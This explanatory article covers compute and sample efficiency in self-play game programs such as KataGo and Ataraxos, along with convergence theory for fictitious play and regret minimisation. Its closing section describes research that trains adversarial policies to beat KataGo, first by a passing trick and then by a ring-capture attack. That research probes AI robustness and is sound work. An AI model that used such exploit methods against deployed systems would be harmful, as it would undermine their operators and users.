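If a game has a smaller version, experiments that use little compute can give a rough estimate of how much the full game needs. Jones found that forecasts for larger boards improved quickly with each small board added to the fit. By the formula above, perfect play on an 11×11 board, which Jones didn't test, would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. As a check on the ratings, Jones also rated every program only by its games against one top program. That fit has a slope of 600 instead of 510 and gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 11×11 board, more than five times as many. Forecasts of this kind are accurate to about an order of magnitude.

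If a game has no smaller version, developers need short training runs to find the slope, because using another game's slope is risky. For example, a program 400 Elo points short of its target needs about 6 times the compute at Hex's slope, but about 66 times at Connect Four's.

Short runs can't show where the strength curve will flatten, or sometimes even where it will start to rise. Training on full-size Generals.io maps made no real progress until Straka and colleagues moved the two generals close together. The curves also don't include human players, so developers still have to test a program against people.

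Most of the evidence on scaling in self-play comes from two-player board games with no hidden information. One exception is a 2021 study of simulated humanoid footballers, in which Neumann and Gros calculate that strength grew as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.5. All of these scaling curves assume that the training method stays the same. Ataraxos became stronger than DeepNash at Stratego with about a thirtieth as many training games, which no one could have predicted from a curve fitted to DeepNash's training.

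## What makes fewer games enough?

Fewer games are enough when a program learns more from each one. Some methods train the network on more information about a finished game than who won. Others start the program from human play or control how fast its play changes. Many other improvements don't reduce the number of games, but make each game take less computation or finish the same training sooner. The clearest large reduction in the number of games is in Stratego, where Ataraxos used about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, though experiments explain only part of that difference.

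### Fewer games, cheaper games and less waiting

The compute in a training run is the number of games multiplied by the compute per game. The time it takes also depends on how many machines share the work. A change can lower one of these and raise another:

| Change | Number of games | Compute per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster simulator | Unchanged | Lower | Shorter |
| Batches eight times as large (OpenAI Five's test) | About 3.2 times as many | About the same | About 40% as long |
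| Training on a quarter of the moves (Generals.io) | About the same | Lower | Shorter |

A faster simulator can't reduce the number of games a program needs, because the program learns the same amount from a game however quickly the machine plays it. On the same 64-thread machine, the simulator that Straka and colleagues wrote for Generals.io runs about 78 times as many turns per second as the previous one. The old simulator would have taken about 53 days to run the agent's 40 billion training turns, not counting time for the neural network. The faster simulation led the developers to use far more games.

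### KataGo

The Go program KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 1.4 GPU-years of training, about a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF used on the same type of chip. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimates in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that the program was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project.

Most of this saving came from cheaper games. KataGo played 4.2 million games, not many fewer than the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and just over half of them were on boards smaller than 19×19. Wu started with a small network and moved to larger ones as training went on:

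| Network | In use until | Cost per evaluation, compared with the largest | Games so far | Rough strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | Day 0.75 | 4% | 0.4 million | Strong to top amateur |
| 10 blocks | Day 1.75 | 13% | 1.0 million | Strong professional |
| 15 blocks | Day 7.5 | 42% | 2.5 million | Superhuman |
| 20 blocks | Day 19 | 100% | 4.2 million | Superhuman, above ELF |

**Mixing short and long searches.** AlphaZero's value estimate learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. But its policy learns from the search, and a short search rarely improves on the network's first choice. KataGo therefore ran a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and a fast search of 100 on the rest, later raising these to 1,000 and 200. It trained only on the fully searched moves.

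The early settings average 225 simulations per move (0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100), so the same compute produces about 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 simulations on every move. It produces only a third fewer policy examples, since each one takes 900 simulations on average instead of 600. In Wu's tests, this mixture beat fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations.

**Forced exploration.** Random noise at the root of the search draws attention to unusual moves, but a good move may look bad on its first visit and never get another. KataGo guarantees each move it has tried at the root at least

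√(2 · P · N)

visits, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of visits to all moves so far. A move with a probability of 0.1 gets at least 11 of the first 600 visits. Most such moves really are bad, and training on the raw visit counts would teach the network to play them. KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training, except where the search would have made them anyway because the move turned out well.

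**Predicting territory and score.** The result of a Go game alone doesn't show which part of the board a program misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end and what the score will be. Each 19×19 game then provides 361 training targets for territory as well as the result, and misjudging a corner produces a large correction for that corner. Wu suggests, as a general rule, that a network should also predict the smaller events that make up an outcome.

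The layers in a Go network usually combine information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. KataGo's global pooling layers compute the average and maximum of a feature over the whole board and feed them back to every point. This helps because the best local move can depend on the overall position. For example, strong players who are ahead tend to choose simple moves everywhere.

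KataGo also predicts the opponent's next move and takes some facts about Go as input, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. To measure each method, Wu trained a version without it for about two days and compared it with the main run at the same compute:

| Removed method | Elo after two days | Extra compute needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Predicting territory and score | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
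| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 times |
| Mixing short and long searches | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Forced exploration with pruned targets | 1,276 | 1.25 times |

Apart from the mixed searches, these methods barely change the compute needed to play a game, so they should reduce the number of games needed by about the same factor as the total compute. The six factors multiply to about 9.1, and the four that don't depend on Go multiply to about 3.6. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several methods were still becoming more useful when the tests ended. There is no such breakdown for the rest of the fiftyfold reduction in compute relative to ELF, but Wu attributes some of it to differences in engineering.

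Mixed searches and forced exploration have also worked in another program. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that each made learning more efficient when added to Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero that starts many training games from positions other than the opening.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, Ataraxos trained on about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues report that it used about a hundredth as many training examples, about 50 billion compared with DeepNash's 5 to 10 trillion.

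Much of the gap between those two fractions comes from filtering the training data. Ataraxos made 208 billion moves in training but learned from at most a quarter of them, the ones whose results differed most from its value estimates. If it had learned from every move, it would have used between 1/48 and 1/24 as many examples as DeepNash, roughly the same reduction as in games.

Sokota and colleagues give most of the credit to matching the size of each update to the strength of the penalty for straying from random play, and shrinking both over the run. They also credit the filter and several smaller choices:

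- Ataraxos learned its own starting arrangements.
- Its output layer scores each pairing of a piece with a destination square, which learned faster than simpler designs.
- Training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although the site that hosted its matches allows 200. Programs trained with the shorter limit played better, perhaps because it discouraged aimless moves.

The researchers tested the final design by removing one component at a time. With three runs for each setting, removing the filter, the shrinking updates or the shrinking penalty clearly changed how strong the program became. Without the filter, it learned much less from the same number of moves. Other tests used single runs on a smaller budget. In one, the program started from random arrangements, and its progress flattened out, partly because it learned false assumptions about where opponents put their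 pieces. The researchers didn't retune the other settings after each removal, so these tests may exaggerate how much each component matters.

None of the tests explains why Ataraxos needed thirty times fewer games than DeepNash, because none trained DeepNash's method with Ataraxos's network and simulator. The learning rule probably accounts for part of the difference. In the smaller games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, magnetic mirror descent usually became less exploitable than DeepNash's method in the same number of steps. But the two Stratego programs also differed in their networks, inputs and treatment of past moves. Ataraxos receives hand-designed records of the game, such as whether a piece has ever threatened a stronger one.

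The recipe has also needed little compute in other games. In two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, it set a new record with about a hundredth of the compute used by the previous best program.

### Training on the most surprising moves

The Generals.io agent borrowed Ataraxos's filter, with a different result. Straka and colleagues trained five runs for 24 hours at each of four settings. The averages were:

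| Share of moves used for training | Rounds in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo after the same number of game turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

A round took about 9 seconds at 25% and 20 seconds at 100%. The differences in the last column are within the noise. The 25% figure in that column is low because two runs started slowly and were still rated below 1,000, while the other three were above 1,900.

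The filter saved games in Stratego but only time in Generals.io, perhaps because the two teams applied it differently. Ataraxos made 202 updates per round with or without the filter, and the filter shrank each batch. The Generals.io agent kept its batches the same size and cut its updates per round from 512 to 128. Its filtered runs still learned about as much from each game, so they might have learned more with all 512 updates. Neither team tested this.

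### Using the same game twice

Training on each game several times can slow learning, even though it is meant to reduce the number of games needed. Berner and colleagues tested this with OpenAI Five in week-long runs at an eighth of the scale of the rerun. Using each sample two or three times could double the training time, and using each one eight times sometimes stopped the program from learning to play competently. The full-scale system therefore used each sample about once.

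This slowdown is measured in rounds of updates, which all use the same number of samples. When each sample is used twice, a round needs half as many new samples, so twice as many rounds require the same number of games. If each sample were used three times, the same slowdown would save a third of the games. Reuse therefore saved few games or none, and it doubled the work of updating the network.

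Training also slowed significantly when the data was only about eight rounds, or a few minutes, old. In an early design, the machines that played the games sent their data only when a game ended. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and training on it was often useless or harmful. In the final design, the machines sent data about every half minute of play.

KataGo reused data far more successfully, training on each recorded position about four times on average. It drew from a store of recent positions that grew from 250,000 to about 22 million. QZero, the Go program that learns without search, also trains from a large store of old moves.

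Some programs need fewer games because of what they learn from each stored move. OpenAI Five used a policy gradient, which makes a move more likely if it did better than expected at the time. After one update, both the policy and its opponent have changed, so that comparison is slightly out of date. Suppose the program attacks 10% of the time and the attacks go well. The first update might raise that to 12%. Training on the same games again raises it further, even if the updated opponent now defends better.

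KataGo's policy learns from the results of searching each position. Those results don't depend on which move the program then played or whether it won, and they remain useful until the network has improved a good deal. QZero uses its current network to recalculate the value of each stored move. Both methods can still overuse their data. When Wu ran 600 simulations on every move, KataGo produced so few games that the network began to memorise them, and doubling the amount of stored data didn't entirely solve the problem.

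Ataraxos trained its move network on each move once and its arrangement network on each starting arrangement five times, because a game contains more than a thousand moves but only one arrangement per player.

### Starting from human games

Human games help most at the start, when a program that moves at random almost never wins and so learns nothing from its results. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and during training its agents also received statistics from them, such as the order in which players put up buildings. When trained without human games, it ended up weaker than the game's built-in bot.

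The first Generals.io agent, described by Straka and Schmid in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), is a smaller example. They started with 347,000 recorded games, but in many of these neither player was trying to win, and a network trained on them learned to do nothing. They kept only games in which both players moved on at least 80% of their turns and at least one had a high rating, which left 16,320 games with about 9 million moves. After three hours of imitation training on one GPU, the agent could beat mediocre players but was easy to exploit.

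The later agent trained from scratch and beat the earlier one by 22 games to 1, losing only because of a failed connection. Other differences between the agents could explain this result, so it doesn't show that human games held the earlier one back. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the earlier agent's simulator was so slow that self-play adjusted only the network's output layers and left the rest as imitation had trained it. The later agent also had a different network and far more experience.

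The newer agent's developers solved the problem of random play in another way, by starting the two generals close together. Human games and easy starting positions both get a program to its first wins, so a developer may need only one of them. No one has trained this agent from human games, so it is unclear whether they would shorten its week of training. StarCraft has no equally simple shortcut, because a player must build an army before attacking, however close the bases are.

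### Training inside a learned simulator

If real games are slow or expensive, a program can learn a model that imitates the game and practise inside it. MuZero uses a learned model to look ahead before each move but still trains on real games. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a program almost entirely inside a learned model of a simple game in the style of Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes, with 206 units and up to 6,000 time steps per game.

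The program controls all five heroes on one side and practises in games imagined by a model, which takes the state of every unit and the actions of all ten heroes and predicts the next state. Its opponent, in both imagined and real games, is the program supplied with the game, which never changes, so this isn't self-play in the strict sense. Hand-written rules still decide when new units appear. The model's training data began with 2,000 recorded real games and grew to 10,700. The imagined games last 1,400 steps, while most earlier methods stop after 15 or 20 because their models' errors build up.

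Kieto tested each stage of the project on real games that had played no part in training or in choosing between versions. The program played on the Radiant side, one of the game's two teams:

| Training | Real games won |
|---|---|
| Short imagined games with the game's own rewards | 0% |
| Long imagined games and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More GPUs | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for gaining experience, plus rewards for attacking towers | 33.7% |
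| Retraining the model on the program's latest real games | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and a penalty for straying from the best version so far | 70.2% |

Without the last two changes to the rewards, the program improved for a while and then collapsed within a few updates. It had learned to avoid fights because the model gave too much reward for safely gaining experience. No measurement inside the model showed the collapse, but in real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins.

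Retraining the model helped because its errors were largest in the situations that the program's play led to. The original model predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were in the program's own games, and the retrained model predicted 1.16 times as many. In a controlled test, Kieto froze each model and trained the same program in it twice. The program won 49.0% of real games after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one.

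Kieto's program won 421 of its 600 games as Radiant, or 70.2%, but none of its 600 games as Dire. Its opponent, the supplied program, also loses every game as Dire when it plays itself, so the 70.2% is less impressive than it looks. Winning as Radiant still took some skill, since an untrained program won none of its 300 games on that side. The supplied program won all 300 of its own games as Radiant, in less than half the time.

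The program's play also reflected the gaps in the model. Heroes died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the model, and in real games the program lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The model produced 17% as many stuns as the real game, and the program rarely used a stun to set up a kill.

Kieto used about 46,000 games in total, of which 10,700 were recorded games and most of the rest were played to decide which versions to keep. No comparison run learned directly from 46,000 real games, so it is unknown whether the learned model reduced the number needed, and Kieto doesn't claim that it did.

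## What has been proved about convergence and the number of games needed?

Mathematicians have proved that several forms of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee usually applies to the average of all the policies a program has played, and only for some methods does it also apply to the latest policy. Mathematicians have also proved results about how many games this takes, but these assume that the program keeps a separate table entry for every position. None of them covers a neural network learning full-size Go or Stratego.

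### What "converges" can mean

Let A be a table of payoffs, in which the column player pays the row player A_ij when they choose row *i* and column *j*. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, their distance from equilibrium is the duality gap:

Gap(x, y) = max_i (Ay)_i − min_j (xᵀA)_j.

The first term is the highest payoff of any row against y, and the second is the lowest payoff of x against any column. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is twice the exploitability defined earlier, which averages the two players' losses instead of adding them.

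Average-iterate convergence means that the gap shrinks to zero for the average of all the strategies so far, and last-iterate convergence means that it does so for the newest strategies. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) also defines best-iterate convergence, in which at least one pair of strategies so far has a small gap, though the players may not know which. A win rate that has levelled off is not evidence of any of these, because a program that plays its own copy scores 50% from the start of training.

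### Fictitious play and Robinson's theorem

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is the oldest method with a convergence proof. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each move, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy and plays the best response to it. If the counts so far are x for the row player and y for the column player, the next moves are

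i = the row with the largest (Ay)_i, and j = the column with the smallest (xᵀA)_j.

Training against a pool of past versions imitates fictitious play, with a trained network in place of each exact best response. One round of fictitious play then corresponds to a whole stage of training, so a theorem that bounds the number of rounds doesn't bound the number of games.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players start with rock and, after a tie, prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. The table shows how the average and the latest move compare:

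| Rounds | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to the average earns | Best reply to the latest move earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800, 30,000, 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

As with the pools of past versions, only the average strategy converges. The players also tie every round, so the results of their games give no information about either player.

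*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties and whether they move together or in turn. The proof uses induction on the size of the game and considers a long stretch of rounds. If every move of both players was a best response at some point in the stretch, the running totals of each player's moves can't be far apart, because each total changes by a limited amount per round. The gap between the players' totals is then at most a fixed multiple of the length of the stretch, however many rounds came before. If some move was never a best response during the stretch, the players behaved as if it didn't exist, and the result for the smaller game limits how much the gap grew. Together, these bounds make the total gap grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per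 round shrinks to zero.

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which a player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of which give every move some chance of being played. In these games the player's average strategy never settles on one strategy unless it starts inside the range. A developer who waits for the average to stop changing could therefore wait indefinitely, even though the gap is still shrinking to zero.

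### How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's proof guarantees only very slow convergence. In a game with *m* rows and *n* columns, the gap after *t* rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten moves, the exponent is −1/18, so making the gap ten times smaller could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2). At that rate, a gap ten times smaller would take 100 times as many rounds. Rock-paper-scissors fits the conjecture, and so does a continuous version of the process, in which players adjust smoothly instead of in rounds. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), the gap in the continuous version shrinks as 1/t.

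In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan used a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to *n* and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. Best responses often tie in this game, and they chose among the tied moves so that the gap shrank only as t^(−1/n). This refuted the conjecture for players who may break ties however they like, but left open the weaker version, in which players break ties by a fixed rule. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that a fixed order of preference among moves gives a rate of t^(−1/2) in the same game.

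Wang then refuted the weaker version with a ten-move game that has no ties after the first round and a gap that shrinks as t^(−1/3). In November 2026, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono constructed a game for every whole number *k* ≥ 2 whose gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

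| *k* | Moves per player | Extra rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 times |
| 3 | 11 | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 20 | 10,000 times |
| 8 | 76 | 100 million times |

The slowdown happens because later play keeps undoing earlier progress. In rock-paper-scissors, after *q* runs of repeated moves, about t = q² rounds have passed and the best move's running total is about *q*. Dividing the total by the number of rounds gives a gap of about 1/q, or t^(−1/2). Wang linked three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel the progress made in the previous stretch. After *q* stretches, about t = q³ rounds have passed and the best total is about q², so the gap is still about 1/q, which is now t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues found a way to repeat this construction indefinitely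 by adding a few moves each time that reset the scores.

So no single exponent holds for every game, and Karlin's conjecture is false in both forms. Researchers still don't know how slowly fictitious play can converge in a game with *n* moves under a fixed tie-breaking rule, since it converges much faster in the new games than Robinson's guarantee requires. They also don't know which games converge at Karlin's rate. The slow games were designed to be slow, and convergence may well be faster in ordinary games. Daskalakis and Pan ran preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs and saw a speed close to t^(−1/2).

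### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimisation and many other methods rely on a different guarantee, which takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose two players have played T rounds of a zero-sum game. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies and *u* the row player's average payoff. The row player's average regret is how much more the best single row would have earned:

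R₁ = max_i (Aȳ)_i − u.

Only the opponent's average matters here, because a fixed row's payoffs simply add up over the rounds. The column player loses whatever the row player wins, so the column player's average regret is

R₂ = u − min_j (x̄ᵀA)_j.

When the two are added, *u* cancels:

R₁ + R₂ = max_i (Aȳ)_i − min_j (x̄ᵀA)_j = Gap(x̄, ȳ).

The gap of the average strategies therefore equals the sum of the players' average regrets. All nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors above were ties, so *u* is 0, each player's average regret is 0.22 and the gap is 0.44.

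Any learning rule whose average regret shrinks to zero against every opponent must therefore bring the averages to equilibrium. Multiplicative weights is one such rule. After every round, it multiplies the probability of each move by e^(η × payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With suitable step sizes, its average regret shrinks as t^(−1/2), so the gap does too. Fictitious play has no such guarantee, because it always picks the move with the best total. Follow the regularised leader modifies fictitious play by subtracting a penalty for concentrated strategies before choosing, and it achieves Karlin's speed in every two-player zero-sum game.

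### Why the latest strategies still circle

Low regret does not ensure that the players' current strategies are close to equilibrium. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied follow the regularised leader in continuous time, where average regret shrinks as fast as 1/t. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use every move with positive probability, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to their starting point. A measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant, so the strategies circle the equilibrium without approaching it. The theorem about averages still holds because averaging the strategies over these cycles gives the equilibrium.

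With separate rounds, however, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights moves away from such an equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability. Shrinking the step size doesn't prevent this. Each update is a short straight step along the tangent of a circle, so it always ends slightly outside the circle. This causes the 0.5% outward drift per update in matching pennies described earlier.

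Averaging strategies is easy when each one is a short list of probabilities. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is much harder with neural networks, because there is no simple way to average the policies that networks represent. Developers can use a second network to approximate the average, as in neural fictitious self-play, but a method whose latest policy converges doesn't need an average.

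### Optimism and regularisation

Optimistic multiplicative weights changes one term in the update. If u_t(i) is what move *i* would have earned against the opponent's latest strategy, the new probability is

p_{t+1}(i), proportional to p_t(i) · exp(η [2u_t(i) − u_{t−1}(i)]).

The optimistic rule uses the latest payoff plus its change since the previous round, which amounts to predicting that the opponent will keep moving in the same direction. This correction turns the step towards the equilibrium. In matching pennies, with a step size of 0.1 and both players near the even mix, the ordinary rule increases the distance from equilibrium by 0.5% per update, while the optimistic rule reduces it by 0.5%, halving it about every 140 updates.

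Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the latest strategies of optimistic multiplicative weights converge in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. The speed depends heavily on the game. Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any number of rounds, there is a game with two moves per player in which the latest strategies are still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, showed that the speed falls roughly as e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in an equilibrium that uses every move. If δ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the formula gives a slowdown of about 3,000 times, ignoring constants. Convergence is slow because the strategies spend long periods near the boundary, where some moves have almost zero probability and each update barely changes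 the strategies.

Magnetic mirror descent and Regularised Nash Dynamics use regularisation, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and so changes the game instead of the update rule. The latest strategies converge to the equilibrium of this penalised game, so the learner must weaken the penalty or change the reference policy to reach the original game's equilibrium.

These results assume that each player can work out what every move would have earned. A player who sees only the payoff of the move it played learns more slowly. Fiegel and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the gap of the latest strategies can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than t^(−1/4), while the gap of the averages can shrink as t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the latest strategies. The averages do better because an opponent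 near equilibrium makes a player's moves almost equally good, so their payoffs carry little information about which is better. The regularised algorithm that reaches the t^(−1/4) rate needs to know the length of the run in advance, much as Ataraxos's developers planned a schedule for its whole training run.

Hait and colleagues recovered a rate of t^(−1/2) for the latest strategies by letting each player also see the opponent's move. A self-play program always has that information because it controls both sides. Their proof covers only single-round games given by a table of payoffs, not games with a sequence of moves.

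### How many games the theorems require

Most proofs about longer games use the two-player zero-sum Markov game. It lasts H steps and has S states, which both players can see. One player has A possible actions and the other has B. Each step has a payoff between 0 and 1, and chance may affect which state comes next. The learner doesn't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities and has to find a pair of policies with a gap of at most ε.

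Researchers count the games in different units. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives the cost of its algorithm, Nash-VI, as H³SAB/ε² complete games. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, list the same algorithm at H⁴SAB/ε², because they count steps and a game has H of them. The table converts everything to games and leaves out constants and logarithms. The example has H = 10, S = 1,000, A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1:

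| Result | Games | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, which no method can beat in every game | H³S(A+B)/ε² | 2 billion |
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | 10 billion |
| V-learning | H⁵S(A+B)/ε² | 200 billion |

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) introduced the method that V-learning refines. That earlier method was the first for which the number of games needed grows with A + B instead of A × B, which matters when both players have many actions, but the number grows faster with the length of the game.

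The example's target of ε = 0.1 is strict, at 1% of the range, because the total reward in a ten-step game can reach 10. With ε = 1, or 10% of the range, the lower bound falls to 20 million games. Li, Jiao and colleagues report that the Nash-VI figure holds only for runs longer than about S³ABH⁴ steps, which in the example is 10¹⁵ steps, or 100 trillion games. At that length the formula gives a gap of 0.001, so the figure of 10 billion games for a gap of 0.1 is not a proved guarantee. Their own algorithm avoids the S³ factor but needs runs of at least SABH¹⁰ steps, which is also 10¹⁵ here.

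For Go, these formulas require an impossible number of games. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10¹⁷² arrangements. Li, Jiao and colleagues use a smaller figure of 2³⁶¹ states, or about 10¹⁰⁹, but even that is far more than the number of games any training run could play. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games.

AlphaGo Zero's results don't contradict the lower bound, which applies to the hardest game of a given size. In such a game, what a program learns in one state doesn't help it in any other, and the example requires two million games per state. Similar Go positions usually call for similar moves, so a network can play well in positions it has never seen. AlphaGo Zero also knew the rules from the start, and Go has no chance events whose probabilities it would have to estimate. Beating strong opponents is also much easier than coming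 within ε of equilibrium, which requires playing well against every possible opponent.

### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

**Mixed motives and several players.** The regret argument works because one player's gain is the other's loss, so *u* cancels. Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet at a junction. Going alone earns a driver 1, waiting earns 0, and if both go, each loses 10. If they take turns, each averages 0.5. Always going would average −4.5 and always waiting 0, so neither has any regret. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. But if both did that independently, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2.25. Each would do better by always waiting, so these average strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium.

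Low regret does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play that no player could improve on by committing to one fixed move. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that this is a weak guarantee, since such a pattern can consist entirely of moves that are always worse than some other move. Fictitious play can also fail. In the 1960s Lloyd Shapley constructed a two-player game with three moves each in which its averages never settle. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a broader obstacle. No learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player learns without using the others' payoffs.

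The number of samples needed can also grow quickly with the number of players. The multiplayer version of Li, Jiao and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to the product of the players' action counts, which is a million for six players with ten actions each. Some other methods avoid this product, but they are designed to find the weaker coarse correlated equilibrium.

**Teams without shared information.** If one planner chose every teammate's action, a team would be a single learner with a long list of joint actions. This simplification doesn't work when teammates choose separately and can't communicate. Suppose two teammates win only by going the same way. Going left together and going right together are equally good, so neither player can tell which way the other will go. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact way to turn such a team into a single decision-maker, but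 it requires knowing the game's probabilities in advance, so it helps with planning more than with learning from play.

The theorems in this section assume that each table entry is updated separately, so they don't apply to neural networks. A network's weights affect its choices in every position, so an update that improves one position can make another worse. The evidence for networks therefore comes from experiments. Rudolph and colleagues measured exact exploitability, and in larger games researchers can train an adversary and measure how much it wins. Bai and colleagues proved that learning a best response to a fixed opponent can be computationally hard in Markov games, which is one reason an adversary may miss a weakness.

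## Can programs that mastered a game by self-play still be beaten?

Yes, a program that beats almost everyone can still lose repeatedly to an opponent that plays badly by ordinary standards but steers the game into positions the program misjudges. Self-play leaves these weaknesses because the program learns only from positions that come up in its own games.

### What a high win rate leaves open

In April 2019, a few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game. Excluding those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Its 42 losses came against only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. They may have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly, or they may have been better than the other teams.

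A win rate is an average over the opponents a program has played, while exploitability measures how it does against the worst possible opponent for it. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the program, which share its mistakes. If one kind of position came up in one self-play game in 100,000, the program would meet it 566 times in 56.6 million games, roughly the number KataGo had played by mid-2022. If the program misjudges the position, its copy probably does too and won't exploit the mistake. The mistake then rarely makes the program lose, so training does little to correct it.

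### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a much smaller network, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to be able to run that network on any position but didn't need to see its weights.

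The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it wouldn't lose every game. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the team gradually increased the number of simulations KataGo ran per move, up to 131,072.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo lost because territory with enemy stones in it doesn't count under the rules it trained on. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

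They repeated the training against this patched version and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary used 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of KataGo's training compute, and about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
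| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations per move. Extra search does help, but it isn't a practical defence, because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

The adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones. In Go, a connected group is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured. A human amateur would see the danger and capture the small group in the middle first.

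Search does little to correct the network's errors because it relies on the network's own evaluations. If those evaluations are wrong for every position until just before the capture, averaging them gives another wrong answer. The search has to reach the capture itself, which may be many moves away.

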